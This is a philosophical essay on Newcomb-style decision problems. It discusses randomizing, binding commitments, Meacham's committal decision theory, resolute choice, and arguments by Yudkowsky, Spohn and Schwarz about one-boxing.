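| What the predictor does | Chance that the opaque box is full | Average payoff at p = 0.51 |
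|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty if she randomizes (Nozick) | 0% | $490 |
| Fills the box with probability p (Aaronson) | 51% | $510,490 |
| Fills the box if p is at least one half | 100% | $1,000,490 |

Someone who one-boxes for certain gets $1,000,000 from this predictor. In the last row, a follower of EDT would therefore use the device to gain an extra $490. She would no longer be a one-boxer in the usual sense, and she would no longer face a choice between the million and the sure sum. An author who allows coins has to prevent this, as Nozick's and Aaronson's rules both do.

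### A predictor who punishes coin tosses

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells support a counterexample to CDT with a ban on randomizing. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the two boxes. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put all $100 in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

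Spencer and Wells think that she should take the envelope, since whichever box she chooses will probably be empty. CDT never recommends this. Whatever she believes about the prediction, her expected values for the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more.

They assume in a footnote that the agent can't randomize. Perhaps she is unable to, or perhaps it would be unwise, because the Frustrater is very good at detecting it and "punishes the agent severely for doing so". Unlike Nozick's empty box, this punishment is an effect of what she does, so CDT counts it against randomizing. The punishment needn't be severe. If the Frustrater detects 90% of coin tosses, a $12 fine lowers the average value of a toss from $50 to $39.20, which is less than the envelope holds.

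The counterexample works only if some such rule excludes coin flips. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B is worth $50 on average whatever the Frustrater predicted, so both theories rank it $10 above the envelope. Putting $60 in the envelope would make it better than the coin, but CDT would then also recommend the envelope to an agent who expected the same amount from each box. CDT rejects the envelope regardless of what the agent believes about the boxes only if the envelope holds less than $50, and in that case the coin is better.

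Spencer and Wells also give a realistic case, in which nobody punishes coin tosses. A commuter can take one of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower. Because commuters think alike, the highway she chooses is probably the slow one. Tossing a coin doesn't help her, because it gives her an even chance of a small gain or a large loss. But that imbalance also makes the case a weaker test of CDT. If the fast highway is five minutes quicker than the ferry and the slow one takes an hour longer, CDT recommends a highway only to someone who is more than 92% confident that it is the fast one. An undecided commuter takes the ferry under either theory.

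Splitting the choice into two steps would also change CDT's advice about the Frustrater. Suppose the agent first decides whether to give up the envelope, and chooses between the boxes only if she does. At the first step, she can foresee that she will probably pick the empty box, so CDT tells her to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells reply that this is "a different decision problem", and that the Frustrater might also punish her for dividing up her choice.

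Ahmed likewise holds that binding turns Newcomb insurance into another problem. Both changes affect how much the agent controls at one time, but not the amounts of money at stake. Schwarz relied on this kind of difference in his reply to Ahmed. So it seems reasonable to count the versions with and without binding as separate problems, although this doesn't settle which one a real agent is likely to face.

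### Death in Damascus and a coin for sale

Sometimes an author offers the agent a coin to test whether she will pay for it. The best-known example builds on Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. In that story, a man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death can no longer change the city where he will wait for the man.

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds a merchant who will toss a fair coin for a small fee and let it decide where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, values survival at 10 units and death at zero. With a fee of 1 unit, the average payoffs are:

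| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| He goes to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| He stays in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| He buys the coin toss | 4 | 4 |

If Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, the man has a 10% chance of surviving when he chooses a town himself and a 50% chance when he uses the coin. Under EDT, choosing is worth 1 unit and the coin is worth 5, so he should be willing to pay up to 4 for the toss.

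CDT recommends against paying any fee for the coin. If a is his credence that Death is in Aleppo, going there is worth 10(1 − a) and staying is worth 10a. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, which is better than the coin's value of 5 minus the fee, however small the fee is. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also relies on his counterexample to argue for a new theory, functional decision theory.

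*Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, by Solomon, considers one way of defending CDT against both coins and envelopes. Solomon claims that the Frustrater poses no new threat to CDT if the agent is averse to risk, since the envelope contains a certain $40 and each box is a gamble. But Solomon admits that risk aversion can't be the whole answer to cases like Ahmed's. There, the man who pays the merchant doesn't get certainty, because he still has an even chance of dying.

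Another defence, in a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*, is that a causal reasoner may never settle on a town. As soon as he leans towards one, the other looks better, so he remains undecided until something other than his reasoning breaks the tie. To him, the result looks like chance. How well he does depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie will break. With a fee of 1 and an otherwise infallible Death, the post's first calculation gives these average payoffs:

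| What Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin toss, which is the case Ahmed's argument needs. The post argues that CDT may not recommend indecision even then. A man who knows he is undecided expects Death to be waiting wherever he ends up, so buying the toss or going straight to either town looks better than staying undecided. But if he becomes sure that he will buy the toss, going straight to Aleppo looks better than buying it, because it seems to give him the same even chance for free. On this argument, CDT supports none of his choices and no state of indecision.

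According to the post, this is awkward but not absurd. It suggests a version in which tossing the coin means losing both arms. Someone who is sure he will toss it thinks he would have an even chance of surviving in Aleppo with his arms intact, so tossing no longer looks obviously rational. This is unlikely to persuade a follower of EDT, who will reply that if he went to Aleppo, Death would almost certainly have foreseen it. The post concedes that if decision theory needs a further rule for ranking unstable choices, a natural one would favour the toss.

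Lu objects that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict everything about the man but not a coin toss, and argues that the case for buying the toss fails once we consider such explanations. But one possible explanation is the ordinary fact that people fall into patterns even when they try to act at random, and a coin doesn't. Aaronson wrote a simple program for a class at Berkeley that predicted which of two keys a person would press next. It was usually right 70% to 80% of the time, even when people tried to type at random. Aaronson couldn't beat it although he knew exactly how it worked, but one student did hold it to 50%.

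Most people would have needed a coin to do as well as that student. If Death were right 70% of the time, choosing a town would give the man a 30% chance of survival, and the coin would still give him 50%. If he knew that his attempts to be unpredictable failed this often, he would have a good reason to pay a small fee for the coin.

Spencer and Wells describe a similar purchase without a coin. An agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other nothing, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor has scanned only half her brain and put the $100 behind the button he expected her not to press. He is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Pressing with her right hand is therefore worth $15 on average and pressing with her left hand $50, so she can in effect buy a coin toss by giving up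 the $5.

Under CDT she should use her right hand, because pressing the same button with it would pay $5 more wherever the $100 is. Spencer and Wells think she should use her left, yet they recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. One difference they point to is that everyone who faces the buttons chooses in a room containing $105, so right-handers can't blame their poor results on having less money in the room. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually choose in a room with more than a million dollars and two-boxers in a room with $1,000.

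### Are the rules arbitrary?

Neal calls the ban on randomizing "an unmotivated restriction". He compares it to a rule that leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Everyone would find that rule odd, and randomizing is at least as ordinary as using logarithms, since people commonly randomize in games.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because flipping a coin makes someone's choice harder to predict and using logarithms doesn't. Neal's example shows that a coin can also reveal what is in the box. Some restriction on coins is reasonable if the problem is meant to involve a reliable predictor. The complaint applies better to Nozick's version, which seems to cover people whose choices remain predictable. In his blog post, Aaronson imagines someone who picks a few words from a childhood memory, counts 27 letters and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor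 that could follow her thoughts would count the same letters, so it would have no need to penalize her.

Neal thinks a ban on randomizing makes little difference in the standard Newcomb problem, because the usual arguments favour either one box or two and give nobody a reason to randomize. The ban in the Frustrater case is easier to challenge, because randomizing would otherwise be the best move and the counterexample to CDT fails without the ban. A defender of CDT can accept that the theory gives bad advice in that case and still ask how often people meet predictors who can detect and punish a coin toss.

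Game theorists in Schelling's tradition would object more broadly. If a player can bet, sign a contract or send a delegate, they treat that move as part of the game and ask how to play the whole game. No one calls it cheating when Schelling's house buyer bets that he won't pay more than $16,000, because arranging the bet is part of bargaining well. The economist Robin Hanson took this view in a comment on Aaronson's post. Like Burgess, he gave different advice for just before the predictor gets its last data and for the point of choice. He regarded this as a standard case of time-inconsistency, in which the best plan beforehand is no longer the best when it is time to carry it out.

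Aaronson agreed, but replied that the problem is strange because it treats those two moments as identical. That fits his view that the predictor has to run a copy of the agent, and that she can't tell whether she is the copy. His reply conflicts with Neal's order of events, in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, so Hanson's first moment has already passed when she begins.

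Including every move is better for advising someone who might really meet a predictor, because she needs to know about the locksmith and the neighbour. But the original question remains, because some players will reach the boxes without having signed anything, and a theory still has to cover what they should take. Similarly, a chess problem that asks for mate in two has an answer even if White could have won more easily ten moves earlier.

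### What tampering can mean

Adding contracts or coin flips to these problems can seem like tampering with them, and it is if they are presented as an answer to the author's question. Someone who asks whether to take one box or two after the predictor has acted learns nothing from hearing that she should have made a binding commitment last week. That advice answers an earlier question, about what to do while she can still influence the prediction.

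But the charge doesn't show that the move is irrational. Kavka introduces the son's proposal as "a useful suggestion", and says that the hitman would guarantee her a day of misery and make her rich. The billionaire's contract has to forbid these arrangements because they would work. Without that clause, signing an agreement with the political party would be a sensible way to earn a million dollars.

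How an author excludes a move also affects whether it is still one of the agent's options. If she has no coin, she can't toss one. If she has a coin but the Frustrater fines people who use it, she can still toss it and pay the fine, and she decides against this just as she decides against taking an empty box. Considering the toss doesn't break the rules of the problem, because the fine is one of its payoffs.

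Authors also have to apply their exclusions consistently. Someone who argues that CDT is defective because it loses to the Frustrater can't dismiss the coin as tampering and then apply her conclusion to people who have coins in their pockets. Similarly, defenders of a theory can't excuse its bad advice to an agent without a coin by pointing out that she would have done well with one. Meacham makes much the same complaint about excuses that appeal to binding.

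## Choosing as if one had committed

Some decision theories do badly only when their followers can't bind themselves. A defender of such a theory can say that its advice is sound and its followers merely lack a useful ability. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003; final version 2004) defends CDT in this way. Its main example has no predictor, but as in Newcomb's problem, the choice that is better whatever else happens leads to a poor result.

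### Satan's apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The offers come faster and faster, so he gets through all of them within two minutes. In Meacham's version, a piece is worth its size to Eve (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many, because she is then expelled from the Garden of Eden. If x is what she gets from the other pieces she accepts, her decision about the first piece looks like this:

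| | She accepts finitely many other pieces | She accepts infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the first piece | x + 1/2 | x + 1/2 − 10 |
| She refuses the first piece | x | x − 10 |

Taking the piece gains her 1/2 in both columns, and the same argument applies to every later piece. If she thinks her present choice won't influence the others, CDT recommends taking each piece. EDT does too, if she also thinks that no choice is evidence about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0, and stopping after ten would have given her about 0.999.

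If Eve could choose her whole selection at once, she could pick a large finite number of pieces. No number is best, because one more piece would always be better, but any finite number beats taking everything. She could do equally well with offers that come one at a time if she could bind herself at the start to take only, say, the first million pieces.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a plan she can revise doesn't help her. After eating a million pieces, she still gains something from the next one, and refusing it won't make her refuse the rest. They conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, even though she can foresee the result.

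To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is to take piece 37. The same is true of every other adviser, so they take all the pieces and Eve is expelled. (If the advisers think alike and follow EDT, each has a reason to refuse, since his refusal is evidence that the others refuse too.) They conclude from this example that certain situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

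The binding would have to be extraordinarily strong because, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out, even a tiny chance of lapsing would ruin it. Suppose that after binding herself, Eve still has a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others. Over infinitely many offers, she is then practically certain to accept infinitely many pieces.

A later paper on the case, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, points out that Eve is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. People usually blame money pumps on circular preferences, but hers aren't obviously circular.

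### The Binding Principle

Meacham extracts a general rule from this defence and calls it the Binding Principle. Under this rule, counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. The 2004 paper never states the rule outright, but one of its authors confirmed to Meacham that he had meant it.

The principle would excuse Eve's expulsion and also EDT's losses with transparent boxes and in the bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, but not CDT's poor result when the predictor finished before the agent was born. Asking why a theory's followers aren't rich would then count against CDT alone. Two-boxers could still say that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Meacham thinks this shows only that their position is consistent.

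It would also affect whether a theory recommends itself, a question the philosopher Brian Skyrms raised in 1982. A theory can rank complete strategies, each covering every decision a person will ever face. It is self-recommending if the strategies it ranks highest include the one its own followers will carry out. EDT fails with transparent boxes, because it ranks always taking only the first box above what its followers actually do. CDT fails with Satan's apple, because it ranks stopping after 100 pieces above taking them all. Both theories pass if their followers can bind themselves.

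Meacham's last example adds a long walk to Death in Damascus. A man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from either, with five hours left until nightfall. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is thirsty and wants to arrive soon. But as he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under CDT he should turn round. He wanders back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and be there within an hour, so by the Binding Principle this case would not count against CDT either.

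### Why Meacham rejects it

Meacham compares the principle with what he calls the Mixed Acts Principle, which people might use to defend CDT against Death in Damascus. A mixed act is a choice that one leaves to a chance device. Under this second principle, a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't use such a device.

He finds this implausible because giving the man a coin puts him in a different problem. The man now has more options, and Death, who can predict almost everything else, can't predict the coin, so the man's chance of survival rises from nearly zero to one half. A coin would help him, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to ordinary people just because it would serve the omniscient well. Similarly, Meacham says that telling Eve she would have been fine if she could bind herself amounts to telling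 her she would have been fine in some other situation.

He thinks the principle's appeal comes from a weaker claim, that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could have avoided the result without binding. Dreier's point gives an example that this weaker claim covers. If Eve is certain to slip infinitely often, she will be expelled whatever theory she follows, so none of them is to blame. But the weaker claim doesn't excuse CDT in the original case, where someone following the rule "stop after 100 pieces" would stay in the Garden without binding.

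How the weaker claim applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what counts as avoiding a result. Followers of EDT usually find the million without binding themselves, so some theory does avoid the poor result. But a causal reasoner facing an empty box can say that no theory would get her the million now. She holds the contents of the box fixed, while her critics let them vary with the theory. The weaker claim doesn't settle which comparison is right.

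Schwarz accepts the analogy between coins and binding but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He has argued that an ideally rational agent would be able to randomize, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that she would also be able to bind herself. On that view, Eve is not ideally rational. Arntzenius and colleagues, however, say that being unable to bind oneself is not a failure of rationality. Even if Schwarz is right about ideal agents, people who are not ideally rational still have to decide whether to take the next piece of apple.

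### Committal decision theory

To show that a theory can do better without any binding, Meacham constructs one, which he calls committal decision theory. It recommends the acts that the agent would have bound herself to at the start, if she had been able to. He begins with comprehensive strategies, which specify an act for every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. The committal expected utility of a strategy CS is

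CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a complete way the world might be, and iu(wᵢ) is how much the agent initially valued it. Her initial credence in wᵢ, on the supposition that she follows the strategy, is ic(wᵢ : CS). In the evidential version this is an ordinary conditional credence, and in the causal version it is her credence that wᵢ would come about if she followed the strategy. The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and does what it specifies for the problem she faces.

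Suppose she faces Newcomb's boxes without ever having heard of them, and the predictor is right nine times in ten. Under the evidential version, a strategy that includes one-boxing is worth $799,000 more in this situation than an otherwise identical one that includes two-boxing. If she initially thought she had only a one-in-a-million chance of meeting such a predictor, the advantage shrinks to about 80 cents, but it is still positive, so she one-boxes.

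An agent who chooses as if she had committed doesn't need an external means of binding herself, willpower, or a prior plan. She can also use what she has learned, because a strategy can specify different acts for different credences. For example, the strategy "take an umbrella when you are confident that it will rain" is chosen from her initial point of view, but the act it specifies depends on this morning's forecast.

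Meacham says that rules of this kind avoid the "Why aren't you rich?" objection. That seems true only of the evidential version. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no strategy of hers could have caused a more favorable one, so the causal version recommends two-boxing, and she usually gets $1,000.

Meacham admits in a footnote that the evidential version has an awkward consequence when both boxes are transparent. It recommends taking only the first box, whatever the agent sees. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one in ten agents who follow this recommendation will see that the first box is empty and take it anyway, leaving behind the $1,000 they can see in the second.

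### Why initial credences should matter now

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what looks reasonable by credences she no longer has. He answers that the question assumes a standard of reasonableness. If the standard is maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, the questioner has assumed that the usual theories are right, and if it is committal decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable. As for why anyone should believe committal decision theory, he answers that its recommendations are intuitively correct in several cases where those of the usual theories aren't.

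This reply is fair, but it means that defenders must argue for the theory case by case. Schwarz's case of Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would two-box in the original problem, shows how oddly the theory's advice can depend on initial credences. Suppose that the agent initially thought she had a 1% chance of meeting Newcomb's predictor and a 2% chance of meeting the demon, each right nine times in ten. Including one-boxing in her strategy then gains her an expected 0.01 × $799,000 = $7,990 and loses her an expected 0.02 × $800,000 = $16,000, so her best strategy includes two-boxing. She now faces Newcomb's boxes, certain that this is the original problem and that she will never meet the demon. The theory still recommends two-boxing, although it would have recommended one-boxing if her initial credences had been reversed.

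It is also unclear what her initial credences are, since infants presumably have no opinions about predictors. Meacham suggests that they might instead be the credences a person ought to have with no evidence at all, or those that an ideal subject in her position would start with. He also offers a variant that uses only her present state of mind:

CoEU*(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

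In this formula, cr(icᵢ) is her present credence that her initial credences were icᵢ, and u is her present utility. She works out what each strategy would have been worth for every set of credences she might have started with, and weights each result by how likely she now thinks it is that she started with that set. She therefore doesn't need to know her initial credences, but when she ranks the strategies she still ignores what she has learned since.

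A more recent essay, *coherent care*, takes the same side as Meacham against "naively updateful" theories, a label it applies to both CDT and EDT.

### The drinker who goes to the bar

The most damaging example comes from Meacham himself. A woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar, but believes she will probably give in and drink if she goes. Suppose she values a sober evening there at 5, an evening of drinking at −50 and an evening at home at 0, and has an 80% chance of drinking if she goes. Going then has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 50 = −39, so CDT and EDT both recommend staying at home.

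The agent's best strategy is to go to the bar and not drink, which is worth 5. Committal decision theory recommends the first step of this strategy, which is going to the bar. It evaluates a strategy by how good following it would be and ignores the chance that she won't follow it. Meacham counts this against his rule, and adds only that CDT and EDT also have defects and that a full assessment has to weigh them all.

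One possible repair is to include that chance, valuing each strategy by what would happen when she tried to follow it. Going to the bar would then be worth −39, so she would stay at home. In Newcomb's problem, someone with a 30% chance of taking both boxes on impulse would value trying to one-box at $660,300 and two-boxing at $101,000, so she would still try to take one box.

The repair requires the agent to predict her own acts, which Levi thinks she can't usefully do while deliberating. It also fails if Eve has even a tiny chance of lapsing at each piece. Every strategy then ends in expulsion, so she may as well eat the whole apple, and her original problem returns. And a convinced two-boxer who expects to take both boxes whatever strategy she adopts would gain nothing from adopting a better one.

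### Resolute choice

Philosophers had already proposed that people should stick to good plans. The best-known version is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when considering each step afresh. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what she will want later and plans around it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

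Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a game that McClennen used to compare them. With descriptive labels for the moves, and Row's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | Column reciprocates | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Row moves first. Column always gets 1 more by taking advantage and 2 more if Row trusts him, so he is in the same position as Newcomb's agent. Row expects him to take advantage and therefore plays safe, and both get 2. A sophisticated Column might pay 0.2 for a device that forces him to reciprocate, which would leave him with 2.8. A resolute Column could get the full 3 by deciding to reciprocate and doing so, but Row has to know about his resolve. If Row doesn't know and plays safe, a resolute Column who reciprocates anyway gets 1, his worst possible result.

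Sometimes the conflict is within one person. Yudkowsky describes a game with a 34% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether the player gets $2,400 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. Many people prefer the gamble before the game starts but the certain sum once they reach the second stage. Such a person might pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble and another penny to set it back. A resolute person pays at most the first penny, and her resolve works even if nobody else knows about it.

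David Gauthier applied a similar idea to dispositions in 1986. He held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. On this view, an act can be rational because it comes from a rational disposition, even if another act would have a better result on that occasion.

Meacham considers these proposals similar to his own, but says that they require the agent to have committed herself at some earlier time, while his does not. The difference matters to people who learn of the predictor too late to commit. Someone who has never thought about Newcomb's boxes has no plan to be resolute about, but she can use committal decision theory to work out what she would have planned.

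Arntzenius and colleagues would object that a plan gives Eve no reason to refuse the million-and-first piece when eating it would be harmless. A resolute chooser has to answer that keeping to the plan is itself a reason to refuse. That sounds odd for one piece, but Eve will never stop if she reasons piece by piece, so she has some reason to be the sort of person who keeps to such plans. The disagreement is about whether this is also a reason to refuse the piece in front of her.

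### Paying to restrain one's later self

Yudkowsky agrees that a resolute chooser is better off than a sophisticated one, but thinks it would be better still not to need resolve. If a theory gave the right advice at every moment, its followers would never have to pay to stop themselves from following it later.

Some payments are clearly sensible, so he proposes a test. An agent shouldn't need to pay for an early commitment if people who decide early do no better than people who make the same choice at the last minute. In Newcomb's problem, people who settle on one box usually find the million, whether they decided last week or in front of the boxes. If so, the causal reasoner who pays the locksmith up to $799,000 is buying something she could have had for nothing by one-boxing on the day.

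A two-boxer who would commit early can reply that committing early causes the million to be there, while choosing one box late is only correlated with its being there. Her preferences also haven't changed, since she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout. Yudkowsky admits that his argument comes close to restating the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers. The argument also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about people with and without sealed boxes. If the predictor is right more often about people with sealed boxes, the seal really does improve their prospects.

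He makes a similar argument against EDT with a case called Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random, without knowing which. The first gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda receives a million dollars. She then chooses an ice cream, and gets an extra $1,000 for choosing vanilla. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it.

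When she chooses, chocolate is worth $900,000 under EDT and vanilla $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But if she could commit before drinking, the commitment would be no evidence about which soda she would get. Committing to vanilla would be worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so she would pay up to $1,000 to keep herself from choosing chocolate later. CDT recommends vanilla at both times.

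Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends. Three of them took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. He acknowledges that the sample is very small. But the three one-boxers gave the answers they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and neither CDT nor EDT gives that pair of answers. Yudkowsky proposes timeless decision theory to produce it. Under this theory, the agent treats its decision as the result of a computation that the predictor has also modelled, and considers what would follow if the computation came out differently. A different result would change the predictor's forecast but not which soda the agent was given.

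### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Spohn thinks CDT already recommends one-boxing, if one draws the causal diagram correctly. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, and when asked why two-boxers don't get rich, he used to answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he calls that answer "self-pitying".

Spohn's argument depends on separating the decision from the act. The usual diagram shows the agent's act, the prediction and the money, with no arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn adds the decision, meaning the state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and allows it to have effects besides the act. If the agent decides early enough for the predictor to detect it, the decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to one-box then causes the million to be in the box, without any backward causation,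 so an agent who compares decisions by their effects will decide to one-box.

Spohn illustrates this with smoking. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Under CDT, one should smoke, since abstaining won't remove the gene. Suppose instead that the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire if she could, and so wouldn't smoke. In Spohn's diagram, the decision to two-box is like the harmful desire.

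This works best for the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. In his model, the agent can't regard herself as deciding twice about the same act, because if she expects to decide again later, she hasn't decided yet. Someone who has decided to drink therefore gets the money and drinks the toxin the next day without reconsidering. But Spohn's model rules out reconsidering by definition, so it may not fit someone who isn't sure that she will stand by her decision. Burgess's advice has a similar difficulty, since it helps only people whose commitments last.

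In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn argues that she may still have been committed to one-boxing all along, without having thought about it, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. He says people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

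Spohn's argument does seem weak as advice. Someone who finds that she was always committed to one box can be glad of it, but someone who was undecided when the predictor examined her makes her decision after the forecast, and by Spohn's own diagram for a late decision, she should take both boxes. His argument therefore applies to fewer people than Meacham's rule, which holds however late the agent decides. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different causal model, which includes non-causal knowledge, and also supports one-boxing.

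### Ending up with one box without deciding to take it

Schwarz accepts that a rational agent may end up one-boxing, as an automaton carrying out an earlier plan, but denies that she can rationally decide to. If she makes a decision at the boxes, using what she knows and wants at that moment, she should take both. He thinks theories like Meacham's are reached in three steps. One first binds oneself to one-box in any Newcomb problem, even without expecting to meet one, then extends this to blindly making whatever choices successful agents are disposed to make, and finally drops the requirement that the choices be blind. Schwarz doesn't endorse even the first step. He accepts binding for someone who knows about the problem before the prediction, but thinks that without more information about the world, nobody can say whether a general disposition to one-box would benefit an agent.

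Spohn and Schwarz may differ mainly in wording about people who decide early. Spohn's resolved agent, who acts without further thought, behaves just like Schwarz's automaton. Spohn calls the agent's earlier resolution a decision about the boxes, and Schwarz calls it binding. They disagree more seriously about the person who first hears of the boxes after the forecast.

Meacham's agent is harder for Schwarz to describe as an automaton. She can reach the boxes undecided, compare strategies for as long as she likes and then take one box because her theory ranks one-boxing highest. Schwarz can say she is deliberating by the wrong standard, but Meacham would reply, as he did about initial credences, that this objection assumes the usual standard is correct.

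Schwarz's doubt about a general disposition to one-box comes from Newcomb's Revenge. He sees no reason to consider that case less fair than Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky provides one. Yudkowsky considers a problem fair if people who make the same choice get the same payoff, however they arrived at the choice. His example of an unfair problem is a superintelligence that will kill a person's daughter unless that person picks the box whose label comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. Failing this test is no evidence against ordinary reasoning.

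By that standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, since one-boxers of every kind usually get the million. The Revenge is unfair, because everyone takes both boxes but some people get a million dollars more than others. So one-boxers have a principled reason not to count the Revenge against their theory. But someone choosing a lifelong disposition can't use this standard to work out whether she is more likely to meet the predictor or the demon.

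A detail in Yudkowsky's description of the problem makes the case for two-boxing easiest to feel. The opaque box might have no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see what is inside but can't signal to the chooser. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that she takes both boxes. Yet a week before the forecast, he would have hoped that she was someone who would take only one.

The online essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests separating these two hopes. It treats the reason for one-boxing as something like cooperation with one's past self, which lies outside decision theory but leads to the same choices. A causal reasoner could accept this reason in the same way she accepts a reason to keep a promise. The account fits people who once wanted to be one-boxers better than people who had never heard of the problem and so had no earlier wish to honor.
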